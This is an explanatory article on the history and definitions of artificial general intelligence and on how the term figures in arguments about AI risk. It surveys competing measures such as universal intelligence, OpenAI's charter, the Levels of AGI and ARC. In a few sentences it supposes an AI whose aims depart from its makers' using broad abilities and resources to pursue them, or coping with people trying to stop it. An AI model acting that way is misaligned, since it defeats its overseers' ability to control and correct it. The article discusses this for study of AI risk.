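# How the concept of artificial general intelligence is used and criticised in debates about AI risk

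## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and ability of a human mind. Definitions vary, but *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, gives the common one as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. There is no generally accepted test for AGI, but the term appears in company charters, government strategies and many of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

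AI researchers had hoped to build machines with human abilities since the 1950s, long before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Repeated failures made such predictions embarrassing. The term dates from the 1990s, by which time most of the field had turned to smaller problems with measurable results.

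### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, considered what would happen to the balance of power if several countries acquired "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. He supposed that such machines might double in number every fifteen minutes or so. A country that began its military build-up one doubling late would then face a rival with twice its forces, so each side would feel pressure to start building up first and, in a crisis, to strike first.

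Late in the paper, Gubrud discusses AI as a second source of the same danger. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace a person in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

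Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence by its ability to replace people because, in his view, people limit the scale of industry and war. They tire, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. A fully automated war machine would obey "without delay or resistance". A fully automated industry could also, in principle, build more of itself, which would bring back the problem of doubling. His argument about AI therefore does not depend on molecular assemblers, which nobody has made yet.

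### The revival of the term

The people who made the term common had not read Gubrud. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's 1997 paper only some years later.

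One of those alternatives was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the term implied existing systems were weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, the IBM program that had beaten the world chess champion. They also objected that philosophers already used it, following John Searle, for the claim that a suitably programmed machine really has a mind. "AGI" avoided both problems, and it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

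The label "AGI" was useful because interest in the goal was partly hidden. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 revealed that many AI researchers were pursuing AGI projects privately and kept quiet for fear of their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. Goertzel kept it open to every technical approach, so "AGI" came to name a goal rather than a particular way of reaching it. He also acknowledged that a main purpose of this community-building was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects.

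Outsiders remember the term's introduction differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to people who felt that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field, and who wanted "to get back to that original goal". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, heard it as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although much of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, because a name that presents one group's aim as the field's real goal is likely to sound like a slight to other researchers.

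### Generality and level of ability

The term combines two properties that can vary separately. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and level of ability is how well it handles each of them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The early language models were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything.

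Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that a program trained only to predict the next word can become general because doing that task well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Once a model has learned that much, there is no obvious limit to what one can ask of it. On this view, generality arrived with language models, and in 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here. Someone who also requires human-level performance on most tasks will give a later date, but may agree with them on all the facts about the models.

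Goertzel conceded in the 2011 account that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. A paper Goertzel presented at the 2010 AGI conference had therefore formally defined "generality of intelligence" as distinct from "degree of intelligence". People mostly ignore this distinction in everyday use, and saying only that a system "is AGI" leaves unclear how broad its abilities are and how good it is at each kind of problem.

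### Superintelligence and jagged capabilities

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects. The founders of the AGI community expected it to follow AGI because they saw no reason why human intelligence should be a limit; "the human level is an arbitrary point", as Goertzel told Musser. Gubrud had made a stronger claim in 1997: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." A machine with a human engineer's understanding would also have instant access to databases and fast calculation, and would never need a break. Its owners could make as many copies as their factories allowed, and no copy would need twenty years of schooling.

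If that is right, the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be short, and many writers no longer distinguish the two. Agüera y Arcas complains that people now often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or something about consciousness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a journal of the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as synonyms and defines both as an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A forecast of "AGI" in that sense is a much bolder claim than a forecast of AI that can do an ordinary office job.

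Progress in AI has been uneven. Researchers use the phrase "jagged capabilities" to describe superhuman ability on some tasks alongside failure on others that people find easy. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is an early statement of this pattern. It holds that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and vice versa. For example, computers did advanced mathematics long before robots could fold laundry. Mitchell says that as machines continued to struggle with physical objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

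Jaggedness matters for risk because an AI system can gain a dangerous skill well before its other skills catch up. METR, drawing on evidence up to spring 2025, cited a test in which evaluators 72% of the time preferred an AI model's plans for making chemical and biological weapons to plans by experts with doctorates. Language models of that period could not reliably solve professional-level hacking problems. A system with such uneven skills has no single level of ability to compare with a human's. Gubrud expected this, writing that AI would probably "evolve through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

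### The intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to do AI research would rapidly improve its successors. If a company built a system as good at AI research as its own staff, it could run thousands of copies, which would find improvements faster than the staff could. The improved system would be a better researcher, so it would find the next improvements sooner still, and the cycle would repeat. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Gubrud took it from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written in 1993 of a "technological singularity", a point past which nobody can foresee what happens.

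The cycle won't necessarily accelerate. Each improvement makes the machines better at research, but the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Progress speeds up if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries, and slows otherwise. Scarce computing power would also hold it back, as would experiments that take weeks however clever the experimenter.

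People often describe the intelligence explosion hypothesis in terms of AGI, as Gubrud did with machines of "human-equivalent" general knowledge and reasoning. Strictly, the cycle only needs skill at AI research, which is one occupation among many. Accordingly, METR notes that AGI could arrive sooner if systems short of AGI automate much of AI research. An explosion might therefore begin before anyone has built a machine that meets the usual definitions of AGI.

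### Why writers on catastrophic risk took it up

Many technologies become more dangerous gradually, but writers on catastrophic risk had several reasons to expect a steeper rise around AGI. The oldest is Gubrud's point that people act as a brake. Automating the last tenth of the work in a process can change more than automating the first nine tenths. If people must still do that last tenth, and the steps must be done in sequence, the process can run at most ten times faster than before, however fast the machines are. When machines do all the work, that limit disappears, and so does the chance that someone involved will object.

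Another reason is that a general system could pursue many different goals. METR ties the severe risks of AGI to its "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, including malicious goals". A malicious person can only use a chess program to play chess, but could use a general system to help design a pathogen, break into a power company's network and run a propaganda campaign. If the system's own aims departed from what its makers intended, it could use the same range of abilities to pursue them, and if it already ran large parts of a company or an army, it would have the resources to do so.

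The most dramatic reason for concern was the intelligence explosion, which implied that people might get only one chance to set the machines' goals correctly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Muehlhauser then led, called its field "Friendly AI" and sought to ensure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay so. Goertzel, who advised MIRI and also hoped to build AGI, told Muehlhauser that this wording of the problem had "an awful lot of assumptions" built into it. He preferred to ask how to improve the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI passes the human level, a question whose answers need not involve self-improving machines.

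By 2018 the concern had institutional and financial support. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) lists research centres at Cambridge and Oxford, the Future of Life Institute, and the wealthy backers Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel among those who rated AI as one of the most important issues facing humanity.

These arguments depend on different AI capabilities. The argument about human brakes concerns the complete replacement of people in some chain of work, the one about an intelligence explosion concerns AI research, and helping with a biological weapon takes a handful of skills. "AGI" is a convenient term for all of these capabilities, but systems with uneven abilities could reach them years apart and in any order. METR allows for this when it says that systems short of AGI could pose the same risks to a lesser degree.

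### From a small community to companies and governments

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. He paused before saying the term, and a profile carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him as startled to hear his own ambition aloud. That year he founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's 2018 charter gave its own definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work. Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have also said that they mean to build AGI.

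The term remained imprecise as more companies pursued AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had joined the pursuit by early 2024, admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. They consider the term a vague promise that helps executives raise money and escape accountability. Musser puts the investment guided by the idea in the trillions of dollars. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, joined President Donald Trump at the launch of Stargate, a plan to build computing centres for AI, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow. By September 2026, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI were saying that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined their statements.

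Security analysts had meanwhile taken up the term again, in a context close to Gubrud's. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* for RAND, an American policy research organisation with long ties to the military. The US government has since complicated the terminology. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal agencies' writing.

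According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order takes its definition from an existing statute on artificial intelligence. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, expects Congress to reserve the new name for systems that come close to superintelligence in the older sense, which writers on AI risk still use.

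## How definitions set the bar

A definition of AGI sets the bar a system must clear to count as AGI, and where that bar sits depends largely on what the definition leaves unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Four well-known definitions differ on these choices. Two of them, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, define AGI itself. The other two are more theoretical and define intelligence as a quantity, so anyone who applies them to AGI must still decide how much is enough.

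### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

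In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter believe that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern. They define an agent's value in an environment as the total reward it can expect, which they cap at 1.

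To make the range of environments as wide as possible, they include every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The full definition is:

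Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ stands for each environment in turn, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights can determine whether a specialist or a generalist scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two gets a total of 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets less, 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. If the specialist scored 1 only in the most complex environment instead, its total would be 0.125. If the same total weight were spread equally over the three environments, the specialist would get about 0.29 whichever one it scored 1 in, and the generalist would score higher.

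Legg and Hutter expected real specialised systems to score badly on their measure. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives that skill little weight. A crude program that records which actions have worked in the past would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. The weighting also reduces the importance of nearly everything people find difficult. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights.

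Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on its language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language could change which of two agents ranks higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be extreme. They constructed weightings that favour an environment they compare to hell, where an agent that departs from some arbitrary pattern of behaviour never gets any reward again. Under weightings chosen in this adversarial way, any pattern of behaviour that a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original definition, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Ruling out these contrived weightings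 requires a principled choice of language, and Leike and Hutter saw none in sight.

Even with a language settled, nobody can compute the score. Confirming that a program is the shortest one describing an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually finish and which will run for ever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimate the score, which they describe as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but cannot establish that it has reached it. Legg and Hutter had defended this gap between definition and test by comparing intelligence with randomness, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although any practical test can look for only some regularities.

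The lack of a pass mark is a bigger obstacle to deciding whether a machine is an AGI. The formula gives a scale with AIXI at the top, but nobody knows where people fall on it, so "human-level" has no fixed meaning there. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They deliberately left people out of the formula because they wanted a measure that would work for a fly or an alien machine as well as for a person.

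### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by human work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is easy to grasp and uses no mathematics, but each of its three parts can be read in ways that set very different bars.

The charter requires a system to be "highly autonomous" but does not specify how much autonomy is "high". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, describes autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. This depends on more than the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, and gives the example of an agent whose developers vary how much they involve the user while keeping its model, tools and surroundings the same. On a strict reading of the charter, a company could therefore keep a system below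 the bar by making a person approve every step, and move the same system above it by dropping that rule. On a looser reading, what counts is how the system would perform if people left it alone. The strict reading is of some use in discussions of risk because it identifies systems that no longer have the human check that concerned Gubrud.

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must "outperform humans", so a system that only equals people would not qualify, although it would under the common definition that METR gives. The charter also leaves open which humans the system must beat. Most people cannot translate a Finnish contract into Portuguese at all, so even a poor translation program outperforms the average person, but beating professional translators is much harder. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper,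 compares several definitions and judges that OpenAI's best fits a system that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults. The phrase could also reasonably mean doing better than a typical worker in each job, which is a far lower bar. And outperforming might refer to quality, speed or cost. An employer may well prefer a slightly worse translation that costs a hundredth as much.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly by whether it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not say how to measure work. Suppose that physical jobs make up 60% of an economy's working hours and 40% of its wages. A system that outperforms people at all desk work but cannot do physical work would meet the threshold if work is measured by wages, where desk work makes up 60%, but not if it is measured by hours, where desk work makes up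 only 40%. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues thought that OpenAI probably did not mean to include it, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter's wording does not exclude it.

The value of work also changes as machines take it over. If a system makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping will account for a smaller share of what people pay for, and the remaining human jobs will make up a larger share of "economically valuable work". The bar could therefore keep moving away as a system mastered one occupation after another. Fixing the list of jobs at a date such as 2018 would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't set one.

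METR avoids some of these ambiguities in its working definition, which requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months. This makes experts the standard of comparison and does not require robotics. Including long projects matters because a system might answer any single question better than a lawyer but lose track of a case that lasts half a year.

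Morris and colleagues approve of OpenAI's definition because it concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and because it suggests economic value as a yardstick. Their main objection is that economic value may not capture every ability associated with intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, for example, may have no well-defined price, though they might show up indirectly in book sales or in the careers of successful executives. They also worry that a system must be in use before anyone can observe its economic value. Law, ethics or custom could keep a very capable system out of use for years, and it would then fail to meet the definition for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

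This last objection assumes that "outperform" describes a result in the labour market. The word can also describe a result in a trial, and a company could test a system on realistic work before selling it. The objection applies fully to bars that can be checked only with economic statistics. METR cites one such bar, growth of 10% a year in the world economy, which no system could bring about from inside a laboratory.

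OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which, unlike the charter's definition, does not mention autonomy or work. A system that answers questions very well but never acts on its own could meet this definition but would not meet the charter's.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, examined nine definitions and concluded that setting a single threshold was a mistake. They instead proposed a series of levels, modelled on those that carmakers and regulators use for self-driving vehicles. They set each level by comparing a system's performance with that of people, and separately classified the performance as narrow or general. "General" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

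| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
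| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on some tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

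The ladder proposed by Morris and colleagues accommodates several rival definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived by 2023 corresponds to the Emerging level. Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term, and Morris and colleagues thought that reaching it might bring rapid social change. People who disagree about whether a system "is AGI" can at least state which level they have in mind. However, the name of every level of general AI below superintelligence includes "AGI", so accurately describing a 2023 chatbot as "Emerging AGI" could easily lead to headlines that AGI had arrived.

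The framework also leaves open what proportion of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. A system might reach the 99th percentile in four of ten tasks, the 60th in three and the 20th in the other three. It would be Competent or better at seven, which makes it a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but still an Emerging one if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues said only that the proportion would be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people also have gaps in their abilities. They did not list the tasks either, because they wanted many disciplines and organisations to help choose them, and they expected that testers would have to keep adding new ones. In the meantime, it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level, by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, than to show that it has reached one.

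An overall rating does not show which tasks a system does best. Morris and colleagues warned that strong chemistry skills and weak ethical reasoning could be a bad combination, and suggested that developers publish a model's full profile of levels.

Morris and colleagues rated autonomy on a separate scale, from tasks done without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. In their view, greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users choose how much to allow. They expected full autonomy to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and listed misalignment and the concentration of power among its risks.

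The Levels of AGI framework, by separating the two scales, gives different ratings to systems that the OpenAI charter does not distinguish. On a strict reading, a brilliant system that must ask permission for everything and a mediocre one that runs unsupervised would both fail the charter's test. They pose different dangers, since the first could give its operators great power while the second could do damage through its own mistakes.

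Google DeepMind returned to the problem of how to test for AGI in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and argues that an AGI should match people across the important parts of this range. Testers would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same private tasks, then plot the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. This profile would prevent a high score for reasoning from hiding a low one for memory. Burnell and colleagues found that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lacked good tests, and they were working with academic researchers to build some.

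They also changed the comparison group. Their sample would represent all adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 framework used only adults with the relevant skill. The change may make little difference for everyday reasoning, but it matters much more for the Finnish contract, because the median adult in a general sample knows no Finnish. Two frameworks from the same company, both co-written by Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, can therefore put the same system at very different percentiles.

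### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by task performance, because developers can achieve as much skill as they like at a given task by building knowledge of it into a system or supplying unlimited training data. His main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. A chess program's skill is no evidence of such an ability, because its programmers did the learning and built the results into the program.

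Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. His full formula averages over all the ways in which a system might learn a task, but he also gives a simplified version of what each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and a system that needs more repetitions of the same lesson accumulates more of it. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the task demands beyond what practice has taught. It is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works in the test. The overall measure is an average across tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator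 values each one.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The quick learner needs experience of 0.2, so under Chollet's measure the task contributes 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 to its intelligence. The slow learner needs experience of 1.1, so the task contributes 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The quick learner is therefore four times as intelligent by this measure, although an observer who saw only their final performance would call them equal.

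Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether a machine that consists of a gigantic table of stored answers could be intelligent. They accept that it would be intelligent if it performed well in enough environments, and "simply do not care" how it does so. They also think it odd to judge intelligence by the resources used. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. For Chollet, the table has almost no intelligence because it had the answers from the start and learned nothing. The two definitions differ less for systems that learn, because Legg and Hutter's agents earn reward while they are still finding out how an environment works, so a quick learner does better on their measure as well.

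Chollet also disagrees with them in arguing that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. To compare a machine with a person fairly, researchers must choose tasks that both can learn, set a level of skill that both can reach, and make sure that both start with similar knowledge. Whichever needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent. A general AI in this sense could learn whatever a typical person can learn, with about as little practice.

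Chollet's formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed exactly. As a practical substitute, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only for an exactly correct answer within three attempts. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that psychologists believe are innate or nearly so, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without training.

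An ARC score still measures performance, because it is the proportion of puzzles solved and is not divided by priors and experience. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, found that systems with similar scores differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey compared efficiency by cost, however, whereas Chollet's formula uses information. By 2026 AI models had come close to perfect scores on the original puzzles, and harder sets had followed, up to ARC-AGI-3. *PotARCin* (2026) returned to the original set to test whether a system that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems.

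It is also doubtful whether learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* praises Chollet's definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition.

Learning efficiency is a less reliable guide to danger. A model that can break into computer networks is just as dangerous even if it needed a vast amount of training data to learn how. Learning efficiency matters more for a different concern, whether a system could cope with circumstances its developers never prepared it for, including people trying to stop it.

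### The choices that divide the definitions

A hypothetical system could get different results under four definitions. Suppose it does nearly all desk work better than 99% of professionals, needs human approval for every step, and required an enormous amount of training for each skill. Under Levels of AGI, it could rate as Exceptional if it can also learn new skills. It would fail the charter's test if "highly autonomous" refers to how people actually use a system. It would score low on Chollet's measure, and nobody could calculate its universal intelligence or compare it with a person's. Aguilera Briones argues that further evidence about what systems can do will not settle such disagreements, because the definitions measure different quantities. The psychometric AGI score of 2025 adds another standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult.

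| Choice | Universal intelligence (2007) | OpenAI's charter (2018) | Levels of AGI (2023) | Learning efficiency (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Every environment a program can describe, with most weight on the simplest | Most economically valuable work | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Tasks that people can learn |
| Which humans? | None | Not specified | Adults with the relevant skill | A typical person for the range of tasks, an expert for the level of skill |
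| Matching or exceeding? | Neither, as the scale has no human mark | Exceeding | From matching the median skilled adult (Competent) to exceeding everyone (Superhuman) | Matching people's efficiency at learning |
| Performance or learning? | Performance, including reward earned while learning | Performance | Performance, with learning as one of the tasks | Learning |
| Ability or deployment? | Ability | Open to either reading | Ability, with autonomy on a separate scale | Ability |

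## How an AGI score is calculated

An AGI score is a percentage that measures how close an AI system comes to the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposed the score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds such an adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The paper gives GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57%. The score leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

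### The theory behind the ten domains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces how later psychologists built on his work. They gave many people a variety of tests and used a technique called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually good at mazes too, but only slightly better than average at vocabulary, then rotation and mazes probably draw on one ability and vocabulary on another.

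The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results of a century of such studies in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues, including the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, derived ten domains from the broad abilities and made each worth up to 10 points. They test narrow abilities separately within each domain so that a strong ability is less likely to hide a weak one.

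| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
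| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture of an aeroplane | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on the project's website. The difference is in working memory, where the summary lists 5 points but the detailed results add up to 4. The site only lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these figures describe AI as it stood in the summer of 2025.

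### Tests and pass marks

Many of the points depend on existing exams and benchmarks. For example, a model earns both science points if it gets top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take for university credit. Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles in which one piece of a pattern is missing. The model attempts one version in pictures and another in words. On each, it scores 0 points below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

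GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on induction puzzles when they read a description than when they saw the pictures. Khoja, who also worked on the AGI score, and Hiscott suspect that the remaining weakness is in perception rather than reasoning.

The tests of long-term memory storage have stricter conditions. The tester presents material in one session and asks about it in a new one, with internet search and other external tools switched off. A model might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or still use the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part. Such models stop learning when their training ends, and each new session starts afresh.

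Elsewhere, a zero can mean that a model fell short of a threshold, because most of the tests are pass or fail. A model gets the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of one of these benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. This large improvement earned no points. A model gets 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements, only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, so it scored zero.

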